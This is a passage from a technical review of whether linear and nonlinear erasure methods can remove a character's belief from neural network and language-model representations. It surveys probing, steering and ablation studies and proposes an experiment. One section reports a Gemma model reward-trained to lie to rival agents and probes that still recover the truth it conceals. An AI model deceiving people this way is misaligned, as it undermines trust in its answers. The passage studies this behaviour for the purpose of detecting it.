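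These experiments show that networks can learn to read nonlinear information that is already in their input. Getting around scrubbing would also require a network to learn to write the concept in that form in one layer and read it in another. That is harder because neither step is useful without the other. For example, storing b·q in one layer does not help until a later layer multiplies it by q.

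### Hidden features in small autoencoders

Whether training keeps a concept depends on how the rest of the network uses it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each had 16 input features and four hidden numbers, so features had to share directions. The aim was to make the network stop reconstructing feature B while still reconstructing the others, including A.

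Sharing makes linear removal costly. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that a matrix P keeps A exactly and deletes B, so that Pu = u and Pv = 0. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²), but P sends it to u, which has length 1. P must therefore stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

This factor is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. When the directions are the same or exactly opposite, no such matrix exists. In 30 autoencoders where A and B had opposite directions, LEACE lowered the network's AUROC for detecting B from 0.85 to 0.50 but more than doubled the reconstruction error for A.

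The researchers then trained the networks to suppress B's output instead. With the encoder frozen, the output became nearly silent and its AUROC fell to 0.505, but the hidden activations were unchanged and still contained B. Restoring only the output's bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815, because the signal had remained just below the threshold at which the output unit turns on.

When the encoder could also change, restoring the bias no longer worked. The table shows the size of B's contribution to the hidden numbers and how well new probes could detect B from them. The tree probe is a flexible nonlinear classifier. The last column shows results with a small fixed amount of noise added to the hidden numbers.

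| Training | Size of B's contribution | Linear probe, AUROC | Tree probe, AUROC | Tree probe with noise, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Encoder trained on all outputs | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Encoder trained only on the other 15 outputs | 0.003 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B always absent from the input | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

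Training the encoder shrank B's contribution about a hundredfold, and a linear probe could no longer detect it. The tree probe still could, although a little noise was enough to hide it.

Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output, weakened B just as much, provided that B sometimes appeared in the input. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to the shared hidden numbers only disturbed the reconstruction of those features. Samanta and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this interference increases the loss by an amount that grows with the square of B's contribution. Training reduces this added loss by shrinking B.

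A character's belief in a story isn't independent in this way. It helps to predict what people do and say, so ordinary training would probably work against its erasure, whereas training helped to remove B in the autoencoders. Samanta and colleagues leave features that depend on one another and tests on real models as open problems.

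## Where language models hold beliefs, and what removing those subspaces does

Several groups have searched trained language models for representations of what a character believes. Most wanted to read or control those representations, not erase them, but their results indicate what an eraser would have to remove and where in the text.

### Probes on attention heads

Attention heads in a language model copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained a linear probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and probed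 the last position to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would think so.

Many heads outside the first layers predicted whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted Noor's opinion no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

The design of the stories may explain much of this difference. The pitcher always ends up with almond milk, so the truth of the statement depends only on which milk it names. The story's last sentence reveals f because it describes whether Noor saw the swap. Noor's opinion of the statement is the exclusive-or of these two facts. A linear classifier given only the two facts can be right at most 75% of the time, so the heads above 80% presumably encode their combination.

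In the earlier marble examples, the representation held b and r, and f was their exclusive-or. Here the text gives r and f, so b is the hard label. The label a linear eraser would miss therefore depends on how the stories present the facts. In Noor's case, an eraser for b fitted before the middle layers would probably remove little.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to identify all four combinations of the two labels, and the probes on some middle-layer heads did this reasonably well. The researchers take this to mean that a head can indicate whether Noor's belief matches reality. But a classifier with four linear scores can identify every combination even when no linear probe can read f, so the result doesn't show whether f is linearly readable.

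To test whether the model used these representations, the researchers steered it as it answered questions, adding a probe's weight direction to the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes. They did the same with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly. "Both" means that the model was right about both versions of a story.

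| Steering | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character would agree" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "the statement is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
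| Towards "the character would agree, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. In DeepSeek, it mostly changed which answer the model tended to give, since accuracy rose on false beliefs but fell on true ones, and the "both" score hardly changed. Directions found with belief questions also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on false-belief questions about what a character would do.

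Steering Mistral along the direction of the probe for the character's belief had almost no effect. Even if a probe can decode a belief from a direction, that direction may have little influence on the model's answer, and erasing it might also have little effect.

These were small models that did poorly at the task, while GPT-4 already got both versions right 97% of the time. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a further study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024), found that the belief representations were structured but brittle to changes in the prompt, and that editing activations could correct them. An eraser fitted on one wording of a prompt might therefore miss the belief in another.

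### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can show that a belief is readable somewhere, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash and colleagues traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Suppose that Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and someone asks what Bob believes the jar contains. The model finds the answer in two lookups:

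1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the jar is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies the markers for Bob and the jar to the position of the word "beer", next to the marker for "first drink". The three are now bound together. The effect of this binding is strongest in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the jar, the model copies their markers to the last position. Attention matches them with the copies at "beer" and brings back the marker "first drink".
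4. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookup uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" itself.

The researchers call each of these a *lookback*. The model copies one marker to two places, and attention later matches the two copies to fetch whatever the model stored beside the earlier one.

The best evidence for the second lookup comes from an experiment with two stories. The correct answer was "coffee" in the first and "tea" in the second. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations already contained the drink. Copying between layers 34 and 52 instead produced "beer", the first drink mentioned in the first story. "Tea" was the first drink mentioned in the second story, so the copied activations evidently contained the marker and not the name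 of a drink.

A sentence about visibility adds another lookup. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a marker at that sentence and a matching one at the later words. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing these markers had an effect only when both were replaced together. The match gives the model access to information about Carla when it answers a question about Bob. That information may be Carla's order marker, but with only two characters in each story, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what it was.

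Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one model or size. However, the main stories test ignorance more than false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, and nobody is mistaken, so f doesn't vary.

This mechanism would make b an awkward label for fitting an eraser. Through much of the network, a marker such as "first drink" at the last position controls the answer. If the drinks appear in random order, that marker is uncorrelated with "Bob thinks it's beer", so LEACE fitted to that label would not remove it. The model would still retrieve the answer a few layers later.

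Mentioning the places in the same order in every story creates a different problem. In the standard Sally-Anne story, the basket is mentioned first and is also where Sally thinks the marble is. An eraser fitted to such stories could remove the marker for "first place mentioned", which the model probably needs to answer many questions unrelated to beliefs.

### A value slot shared by belief and reality

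*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests language models on short stories in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The statements about belief and reality appear in random order, so a model can't reliably answer correctly by repeating the last colour. Prompts for models without instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) begin with a few worked examples in different wording.

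In other texts, the model has to work out the belief. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. The model must then complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about three billion parameters failed this test without worked examples, because they were either unreliable or favoured the last colour. Three models with about seven billion parameters passed.

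To locate the belief, Steele and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small subspace, here with eight dimensions, that controls the model's answer:

1. Run the model on a story whose answer is "blue" and on a donor story whose answer is "red".
2. Replace the part of the first run's activations that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the donor run.
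3. Adjust the subspace, without changing the model, until this swap turns "blue" into "red" as reliably as possible.
4. Test the subspace on new stories.

This subspace is better evidence of what the model uses than a probe's direction, because the search selects it for how well it changes the output rather than how well it predicts a label. The search could still find a subspace that can change the answer but plays no part in normal processing.

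Stated and derived beliefs shared a subspace. In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace fitted to one kind of belief controlled the other kind about 74% to 97% as well as it controlled the kind it was fitted to. The stated beliefs didn't depend on what Anna saw, but changing which painter Carol saw changed the derived belief in about 99% of cases.

The same was true of belief and reality. A subspace fitted to answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, and vice versa. The paper reports transfer of 89% to 95%, with an average of 87% in OLMo-2-7B. Replacing colours with materials gave 94% in Qwen2.5-14B. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model has a general *value slot*, which holds "blue" or "red" whether the colour is a belief or a fact.

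They place the slot at the colour word, but their methods section describes the swap at the answer token. The difference matters because, just before answering, the model might represent "blue" the same way whatever the question was. The transfer also worked a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's layers, which is probably too early for the answer to have formed, so it seems more likely that the swap was made at the colour word.

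The belief and reality subspaces overlapped in about three dimensions. The stories used four colours, so LEACE fitted to the colour would remove at most three dimensions, which might include most of the overlap.

An eraser that did this at every colour word would also remove the cup's real colour. Restricting it to clauses such as "Anna believes" would preserve the real colour in the simplest stories. That wouldn't work for derived beliefs such as Carol's, which comes from the word "blue" in a description of something that actually happened to the cup.

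### Separate routers for belief and reality

If belief and reality share a slot, something else must determine which colour the model gives as its answer. Steele and colleagues found this other factor at the last word of the question.

In one test, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but models usually complete "The cup is" with its real colour. A small part of the activations was copied into the last word of "The cup is" from a separate sentence about another object in a third colour. For example, the separate sentence might say that Ben believes the hat is green. The model would then answer "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or "blue" if it selected a point of view. It gave Anna's colour every time.

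A different subspace, fitted to sentences about reality, switched answers from Anna's belief to the real colour just as reliably. The researchers call the two subspaces *routers*. The wrong router had at most 28% of the right one's effect in any model, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router fitted to "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it responds to more than one verb.

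A router encodes whether the question is about someone's belief or about reality, and contains neither b nor f. Every story in these experiments gives Anna a false belief, so f never changes, and the results can't show whether the models represent it.

### Removing a router

Steele and colleagues came closest to erasing belief directly. During an otherwise normal run, they removed a router by projecting out its eight dimensions, then measured how often the model still gave the right colour.

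| Model | Belief questions, before | Belief questions, after | Reality questions, before | Reality questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Each "after" figure comes from removing the router that matches the question. In OLMo-2, removing eight random dimensions, or a router fitted for the wrong position, had an effect of less than 0.01. Random directions are a weak control here, as they were for concept scrubbing. The mismatched router is a better control because the researchers fitted it in the same way as the matching one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models use the routers in normal processing. It is more convincing for OLMo-2 than for Qwen, which answered only 60% of belief questions correctly before any removal.

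The answers moved towards the competing colour, so a model asked what Anna thinks would give the real colour of the cup. It would answer as if Anna were well informed, and would still score well on stories in which people are usually right. An accuracy of zero doesn't mean that the belief has gone, because a model that had lost Anna's belief and was guessing between the two colours would be right about half the time.

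Most of the information about Anna's belief must also have survived elsewhere in the network. These models process text from left to right, so an edit at the last word of the question can't change the activations at "Anna believes the cup is blue". The paper leaves open whether the belief, or the type of question, could still be read from the edited position. Testing this would require training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the activations after the edit, and the paper reports none.

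It does report a different probe, which seems at first to fill the gap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses with an accuracy of 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28, while probes trained on shuffled labels were near chance. So the activations at the colour word carry information about belief and reality, even though the value slot found there doesn't separate them.

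Even combined with the ablation, this result doesn't show that information survived, because the probe used a different model, different positions and unedited activations. The probe's perfect score is also not very surprising, because the words just before the colour differ between the two clauses. The result does show that a search for the subspace that controls an answer can miss information that a simple probe easily detects.

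### How far the router results extend

Steele and colleagues list several limits. Their experiments on the slot and routers cover models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the texts come from a few templates with short names and a handful of colours. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were accurate enough on both kinds of question in only one of five samples of stories, although the transfer between belief and reality was stable across all five. Qwen2.5-14B was accurate enough in all five.

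One control for the routers failed in the Qwen models. Adding a belief router to a question already about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, the result was too close to the random baseline to be informative. The researchers attribute the Qwen failure to activations slightly unlike those the model normally produces.

The tests also cover only reports of what someone thinks, not predictions of what Anna will do because of her belief. A model without the belief router might still predict that Anna will reach for the wrong cup if it uses another path from her belief to her action.

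Removing the router might also impair performance on questions that aren't about belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same researchers studied three models of about three billion parameters and found that belief shares its routing with other departures from present reality, including paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A subspace fitted to one type controlled the others with a transfer score of 0.71 to 0.89. A behaviorist genie would have to reason about the past and about what would happen if it acted, so it would still need the router.

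Removing beliefs about beliefs may require further edits. When Anna has a view about what Ben thinks, the model seems to reuse the value slot but select the answer with a different router. The evidence for each half of that claim comes from a single model. If the claim holds more widely, removing the router for "Anna thinks" would leave the one for "Anna thinks Ben thinks" in place.

### Is the false-belief label linearly readable?

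In the balanced marble stories, LEACE had nothing to remove because f was the exclusive-or of two stored numbers. But a language model may compute an exclusive-or and store the result along a separate direction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, observed this with a different label. In one version of the experiment, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning them into a secret bit. One rule sets the bit to 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q, and the other sets it to 1 if P is longer. The bit is therefore the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which rule applies.

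In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, linear probes decoded both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16. Probes for the bit itself were near chance at those layers, with AUROCs of 0.442 and 0.530, but reached 1.000 deeper in the network. An eraser fitted to the bit at layer 8 or 16 would probably have found almost nothing to remove, even though the model already had everything it needed to compute the bit.

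The bit was useful to the model because the prompt asked for it. A model might similarly represent f linearly when a question depends on whether someone is mistaken. It is less clear whether it would do so when nothing depends on f.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reported that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of two features in LLaMA-2-13B even when combining them had no obvious use. In one dataset, each passage ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". If this is common, f, the exclusive-or of b and r, could be linearly readable in many models because b and r are.

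A reply to the post suggests how this could happen by accident. A model might represent "Sally thinks it's in the box" slightly differently depending on where the marble is. A linear probe could then read f from that difference, even if the model never compared the two facts.

The evidence is mixed. Another reply describes an attempt to reproduce the result with a different model. Probes were over 90% accurate on the two ingredients but at most 75% accurate on their exclusive-or, no better than a single cut-off on the ingredients would be. Some of Marks's own probes also scored well below 50%. Each dataset had only 1,500 statements for 5,120 dimensions, and splitting a small balanced dataset into training and test sets can push scores below chance, as it probably did in the EEG experiments.

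Several replies predict that derived features will be fainter than basic ones. If f is a faint derived feature, LEACE could remove it with little change to the activations, but a later layer could still recompute it from b and r.

### What happened after removing a truth direction

Jayabahu also tried to use INLP to erase a label, a secret bit stated in the prompt, from a language model. The model had to report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Reward training had produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time.

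A linear probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of about 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe may have learned to read the required answer instead of the true bit, because the two are always the same with allies. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had hidden the truth.

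The same ambiguity would affect a belief eraser fitted to stories in which every character's beliefs are true, because a label for where Sally thinks the marble is would also be a label for where it actually is.

Jayabahu then removed between one and eight dimensions with INLP and trained new linear probes on what remained. The scores below are AUROCs. Those under 0.5 are reversed, so that any departure from chance counts as information.

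| Dimensions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

With shuffled labels, this measure reached about 0.58 at layer 32 by chance, so no edit clearly removed the bit. Removing eight dimensions left the bit more readable than removing four did. This may be partly because the researcher fitted the edits to 4,000 examples in 3,584 dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for sampling error. When the researcher used fewer examples than dimensions, the score at layer 32 after removing two dimensions was 0.727 instead of 0.600.

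The model kept answering allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time. Since the bit was still readable after every edit, this result can't show whether the model needed the directions that INLP removed.

Steering gave some evidence that the direction that best predicts a belief isn't the one that most affects behaviour. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of a Gemma model that followed instructions to lie, and looked at conversations with rivals in which the true bit was 1. The accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the direction from the probe fitted only to allies moved it between 16% and 93%. An eraser designed to defeat the best probe could therefore miss the direction that most affects behaviour.

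The secret bit is a fact about the world, so it is closer to r than to b. The new probes were all linear. Neither Jayabahu nor the groups led by Zhu, Prakash and Steele fitted INLP, R-LACE or LEACE to erase what a character believes and then tested the result with a nonlinear probe.

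## What results on gender predict for beliefs

Without a direct test on beliefs, the closest evidence is the work on gender. Applying it to beliefs takes several steps of inference, so any prediction is a judgement and is more useful with a rough probability and a result that would refute it.

Linear erasure will probably leave beliefs recoverable, as it did with gender. After LEACE, a neural network could still predict gender from BERT's representations of biographies almost perfectly. This was possible because classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways, which isn't particular to gender. Suppose researchers fit LEACE to b at a layer where a linear probe predicts b well, then train a neural network on the edited representations. Among new stories with the marble in the same place, the network will probably predict b with an AUROC above 0.8 (80% confidence). Scores below 0.6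 from several kinds of probe, all with plenty of training data, would refute this. The main reason for doubt is that a network might represent a belief as the same simple shift in every story, in which case linear erasure would remove it completely.

Beliefs also differ from gender in ways that should make them harder to erase.

### One label for each believer and question

Each biography in the gender experiments describes one person and has one label with two values, so LEACE removes one dimension. A story with five characters and ten objects has 50 labels for where each character thinks each object is, and 200 more for where each character thinks each other character believes it is. If each object could be in four places, LEACE would remove up to three dimensions per label, or up to 750 in all.

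Erasing one person's belief can also leave it readable from the network's representation of someone else's. Suppose that Sally and Bob are each right about the marble's location in 80% of stories, that their mistakes are independent, and that the marble is equally often in each of the two places. The network stores Sally's belief, Bob's belief and the marble's location as three numbers, each +1 or −1. LEACE fitted to Sally's belief sets her number to zero and subtracts 0.36 times her belief from Bob's number. The sign of Bob's number still gives his belief, and its size is 0.64 if the two agree and 1.36 if they disagree. The sign and size together therefore give Sally's belief.

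It is less clear how well an eraser fitted to Sally and the marble would work for Bob and a jar. Steele and colleagues found that the router combines additively with the identity of the object, which suggests that one direction could serve for many objects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how steering along belief directions affected tasks other than the one used to find them. But it also describes evidence that representations of other people's beliefs change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while representations of reality are fairly stable. If a model marks characters as first or second, as Prakash and colleagues found, an eraser fitted to the first character could also miss the second.

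Changing only the characters' names should therefore make little difference to how well the eraser works. It should do much worse on another character in the same story. It should also do much worse on places that weren't in its training data, because the direction that separates "basket" from "box" need not separate "drawer" from "shelf". In both cases, a linear probe should keep at least half of its original advantage over chance after erasure (75% confidence).

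### Stated in words or derived from events

A biography usually gives the person's gender directly, through a name or a pronoun, while Sally's belief in a story often follows from what she saw. This difference matters more for editing the text than for a single edit inside a running model, where the word "she" also remains available at other positions. An engineer can delete names and pronouns from a biography and still have a usable text, even if some clues to gender remain, but deleting the events that determine Sally's belief would delete most of the story.

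If a belief is erased at one layer, before the model retrieves its answer, it will probably be linearly readable again a few layers later (90% confidence). The prediction would be wrong if newly trained probes stayed near chance accuracy through the last layer.

Sentences that state beliefs outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", would be the easiest training data to produce for a belief eraser. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Steele and colleagues found that a subspace fitted to stated beliefs controlled derived beliefs only 47% as well as it controlled stated ones. A subspace fitted to derived beliefs controlled stated beliefs 89% as well as it controlled derived ones. An eraser fitted to stated beliefs may therefore leave more information about derived beliefs than an eraser fitted to derived beliefs would leave about stated ones. This prediction deserves only about 65% confidence,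 because OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed almost no asymmetry. Equal transfer in both directions across several models would refute the prediction.

### Beliefs change during a story

Researchers can use a single vector for a whole biography because the person's gender label stays the same throughout, whereas a belief like Sally's can change with every event she sees.

Language models track changes in a character's beliefs fairly well. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini texts that first stated what colour a character believed an object to be. If the character then saw someone paint it another colour, the model reported the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see this happen, the model reported the originally stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the original belief after the character had seen the object painted, the model always reported that colour again.

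The label b must therefore specify a time as well as a person and an object. Erasing Sally's current belief may leave her earlier belief in place, and the current belief can be inferred from the earlier one and what she has seen since. The model may also hold little information about her belief to erase until it receives a question about it. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes a story before it receives the question, so it is useful to store markers that would help with many possible questions and look up the answer later.

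If researchers fit an eraser to stories in which Sally never changes her mind and apply it to stories in which she does, a linear probe for her current belief will probably keep at least half of its advantage over chance (60% confidence). The prediction would be wrong if the eraser worked equally well on both kinds of story. That could easily happen if the model writes every new belief into the same value slot.

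### Facts that have to survive

The link between belief and fact is usually much stronger than that between gender and profession. According to the formula of He and colleagues, a stronger link makes linear erasure weaken the signal for the facts more in ordinary cases, where beliefs are true.

The safest prediction is that after LEACE removes b from stories in which people are usually right, a linear probe for r should do worse when Sally is right than when she is wrong, and the difference should grow as true beliefs become more common (90% confidence). This follows from a theorem if the network represents the marble's location linearly. Equal accuracy in both cases would refute the prediction. A neural network probe should lose much less information about r, as it did with the chest X-rays.

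Models can also work without information about gender more easily than without information about beliefs. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated CVs in which they could change one attribute of the applicant at a time. Changing the applicant's gender altered GPT-4o's assessments about half as much as those of a DeBERTa model trained on the data. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's later training was designed to reduce this sensitivity. A developer can accept a model that is less sensitive to gender, but a model that ignored people's beliefs would wrongly predict their actions whenever those beliefs were mistaken.

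### What would a story without Sally's belief be?

*LIBERTy* is a benchmark for methods that explain how much each concept in a text affects a model's output. One such method erases the concept with LEACE and measures how the output changes. Toker and colleagues used LEACE on only one of their three datasets, the medical self-reports, because a symptom can be absent. They consider erasure ill-defined for gender and occupation, where changing the concept means replacing one value with another, so by this standard gender is no easier to erase than belief.

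LEACE's guarantee doesn't depend on an "absent" value. The method moves the average of each class to the overall average, so if half the patients have a headache, the edited average is halfway between the averages for patients with and without one. The lack of an absent value matters when someone wants to know what the model would do without the concept. Even for symptoms, which can be absent, LEACE predicted this poorly. It ordered the effects of different changes correctly 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method, which compared each text with similar texts that had a different value of the concept, was right 75% of the time.

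Gender has something like an absent value in word vectors, since a word such as "table" is neither male nor female. Saillenfest and Lemberger treated gender in these vectors as a concept with three values, and their nonlinear method erased it almost completely.

For Sally's belief, there are at least three candidates:

- **Sally never learns where the marble is.** She has no belief about its location, but the story still reveals something about her mind, which is that she doesn't know.
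- **The story omits whether Sally saw the marble move.** She has a belief, but nobody can tell from the text what it is.
- **Sally isn't in the story.** This removes her belief along with everything else about her.

The second is closest to the goal of erasure. But LEACE fitted to "box" and "basket" produces a mixture of two definite beliefs, which may not resemble the representation of any real story.

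A model edited this way and allowed to answer "unknown" will therefore probably name the marble's real location more often than it answers "unknown" (70% confidence). This is roughly what happened when Steele and colleagues removed the belief router. A linear probe should also still be able to detect whether Sally has a belief at all, because she had one in every story the eraser was trained on. Adding "no belief" as a third value would fix this, but the eraser would have to remove one more dimension.

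Moving every story's activations towards "Sally doesn't know" wouldn't necessarily delete the information about her belief. Simai and colleagues tested a similar edit, which moved a language model's activations from toxic to non-toxic by matching means and covariances. Probes then identified toxic prompts 71.3% of the time, about as well as the prompt's topic alone would allow. But when the researchers reversed the edit, probes reached 84.9%, almost as high as on unedited activations.

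### Reasons to expect more from linear erasure

The best argument for linear erasure is that it may change what a model does even if the information remains. Removing an eight-dimensional router stopped two models from answering questions about beliefs correctly, and linear edits have reduced gender bias in nonlinear classifiers. A small linear edit might be enough for someone who only wants a model to stop using beliefs in a particular task. Researchers will probably be able to find an edit of a few dozen dimensions that more than halves a model's accuracy on false-belief questions in new stories of the same type (80% confidence). If they fail to find one in several models, this prediction is wrong.

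A model that answers incorrectly may answer correctly with a different prompt. Steele and colleagues asked the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning what one character thinks another believes. It was right 11% of the time when the prompt included a few worked examples, and every time when the prompt led it through the reasoning. A low score on one type of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The model was unedited, so the result doesn't show that prompting can get around an erasure.

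Erasure might also become easier as language models improve. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator could erase gender from more capable models with less loss of information about profession, perhaps because those models represent the two more separately. A similar trend might not help with beliefs, for two reasons. First, linear methods may not improve in the same way. In the same experiments, INLP did about as well on Llama as on BERT, and worse on GPT-2. Second, b and r will still be correlated, however cleanly a model separates them.

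### Is there one belief to erase?

The predictions so far assume that a model has a single representation of what Sally thinks and uses it for every purpose. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this.

Researchers described a character standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. They told GPT-4o what the character believed was in each container and which fruit he liked, and the model predicted which container he would open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations, then repeated the experiment with films instead of fruit and waiting time instead of distance. The logic was identical, but the model's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48.

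Researchers had GPT-4o predict a character's action from his beliefs and desires, then reversed the task by giving it the action and asking what he believed or wanted. When they put the inferred mental states back into the original task, the model didn't reliably predict the action it had just explained. If a model infers beliefs from actions in one way and predicts actions from beliefs in another, an eraser fitted to one process could leave the other intact.

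The study covers only the behaviour of one model from May 2024. The model's inferences about mental states were generally inconsistent between the two settings, but those about beliefs correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.18 for desires. A single representation is therefore more plausible for beliefs than for other mental states, but an experiment should check this by testing several uses of the same belief.

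Suppressing one mental concept need not remove another. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, studied three small models whose safety training had made them less likely to attribute minds to themselves. Removing a direction associated with refusing harmful requests made these self-attributions more common, but didn't significantly change the models' scores on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states.

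### A test with marble stories

Researchers could test most of these predictions in a single experiment. Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B would be good models to start with, because Steele and colleagues have already found the value slot and routers in both. The experiment should also include a current open-weight model, since those two date from 2024.

A program should generate the stories so that it can label b, f and r exactly after every event. *LIBERTy* offers a useful way to make matched pairs. Its program changes one concept, updates everything that depends on it, and has a language model rewrite the text with the same background material and no randomness. In the marble stories, the program would change whether Sally sees a move and keep the moves the same.

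In half the stories, b should be independent of r, and in the other half Sally should be right 80% of the time. Some stories should state her belief, and others should leave it to be derived. She should sometimes change her mind and sometimes know nothing about the marble. The researchers should keep some characters, places and templates out of the data used to fit the erasers.

The experiment needs many stories. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, 8,000 examples were too few for complete erasure in 1,024 dimensions. Qwen2.5-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the same ratio would mean 40,000 stories, and 100,000 or more would be safer.

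The researchers would fit LEACE to b and f separately, and TC-LEACE to b with r as the task. As controls, they would remove random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, random subspaces that contain the same amount of variation, and subspaces that LEACE finds with shuffled labels. They would then make these measurements on new stories:

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Linear probes for b, among stories with the same r | Whether the linear edit works on new characters, places and templates |
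| Neural networks and kernel classifiers for b, among stories with the same r | Whether nonlinear information about the belief remains |
| New probes for b at every later layer | Whether the model rebuilds the belief |
| Probes for r, separately for true and false beliefs | How much the edit damages information about the marble |
| Questions about what Sally thinks, where she will look and where the marble is | Whether the edit changes behaviour, and whether different uses of a belief fail together |

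Because r is fixed, the probes for b also test for f. For the neural networks, the researchers could follow Simai and colleagues, who trained each probe three times from different starting weights and kept the highest score. They should ask the questions with and without a prompt that leads the model through the reasoning, and offer "unknown" as an answer. They should also run the edited and unedited models on the same hardware, because Simai and colleagues found that switching to another type of graphics processor changed 232 of 1,000 texts from an unedited model.

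A successful eraser would reduce the accuracy of every probe for b to near chance at the edited layer and all later ones, while barely changing the results of probes and questions about r. If only the answers about Sally changed, the edit would have disabled a behaviour without removing the information.

The researchers could also use the same stories to test the comparison with gender directly. The program would choose each character's gender at random, and the researchers would erase gender from the same activations with the same methods. They would then repeat the test with stories in which gender correlates with the marble's location as strongly as belief does. If gender became as hard to erase as belief, the correlation would explain most of the difference. If belief were still harder to erase, the more likely explanation would be that the model can work out the belief again from the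 events.
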